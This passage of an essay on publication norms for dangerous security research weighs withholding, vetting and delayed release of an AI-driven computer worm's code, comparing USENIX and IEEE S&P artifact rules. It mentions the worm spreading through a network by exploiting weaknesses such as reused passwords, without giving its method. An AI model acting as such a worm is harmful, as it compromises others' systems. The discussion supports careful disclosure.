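That is a reasonable aim, but withholding the details limits scrutiny. Other researchers can't tell whether the result would hold for most small models or only for this one, or how much of the success came from the surrounding software. They also can't test the worm on a network with better defences, which matters because Guan and colleagues describe their network as a worst case, with no barriers between its parts, and expect even basic barriers to substantially limit the spread. A team checking the result independently would have to build its own worm, so withholding the details could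 lead to more worms.

Support from other experts can't replace a second experiment. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* quotes David Lie, a professor familiar with the research but not directly involved in it, who called it a "wake-up call". Lie works at the University of Toronto, as do several of the worm's authors. The article doesn't mention any attempt to repeat the experiment.

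### Sharing with a few people, or later

Researchers can share dangerous details with selected people. Guan and colleagues are working with their university on a vetting process that would let qualified researchers request access to the code for defensive work. USENIX similarly lets authors put sensitive artifacts in an archive that restricts access. Authors who can't release their materials at all can still apply for the functional and reproduced badges. Reviewers must keep the materials confidential and delete them afterwards.

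IEEE S&P is stricter. It allows authors to delay the release of an exploit but expects every evaluated artifact to become public eventually. If the worm's code stays private, it could still qualify for a reproduced badge at USENIX Security, but probably not at IEEE S&P. IEEE S&P's rule lets readers eventually see what the reviewers approved, but for an attack this dangerous, a confidential check by two outsiders seems better than no check.

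Public release reaches far more people than the few teams likely to repeat an experiment. Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences. Those on Zenodo, a public archive, averaged 1,283 downloads per record, and 84 percent of the records had at least 50. Some downloads came from reviewers, and the figures are not evidence of misuse, but authors can't know who has downloaded their code.

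One drawback of vetting is that somebody has to decide who is qualified. A university can probably recognise another university's security group, but it may turn away an independent researcher. Independent researchers are among those who benefit most when an attack needs only cheap equipment, but the low price doesn't help them check the result if they can't get the instructions.

Researchers can instead wait for a fix and then publish everything. The GPUThor team, for example, published its paper more than four months after telling Nvidia about the attack. Waiting works best when the manufacturer can repair the weakness with an update and most owners install it. It works less well for a microphone that responds to light or a server processor whose memory encryption can't be changed, because the devices already sold will stay vulnerable.

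A successful fix also makes the attack harder to repeat. Once devices have updated themselves, a second team needs one that still runs the old software, and the manufacturer may not let owners reinstall it. Researchers can help by keeping an unpatched device and lending it out.

The worm can exploit many known weaknesses, including reused passwords, so no single update would stop it. There is therefore no obvious date after which the researchers could safely publish the rest.
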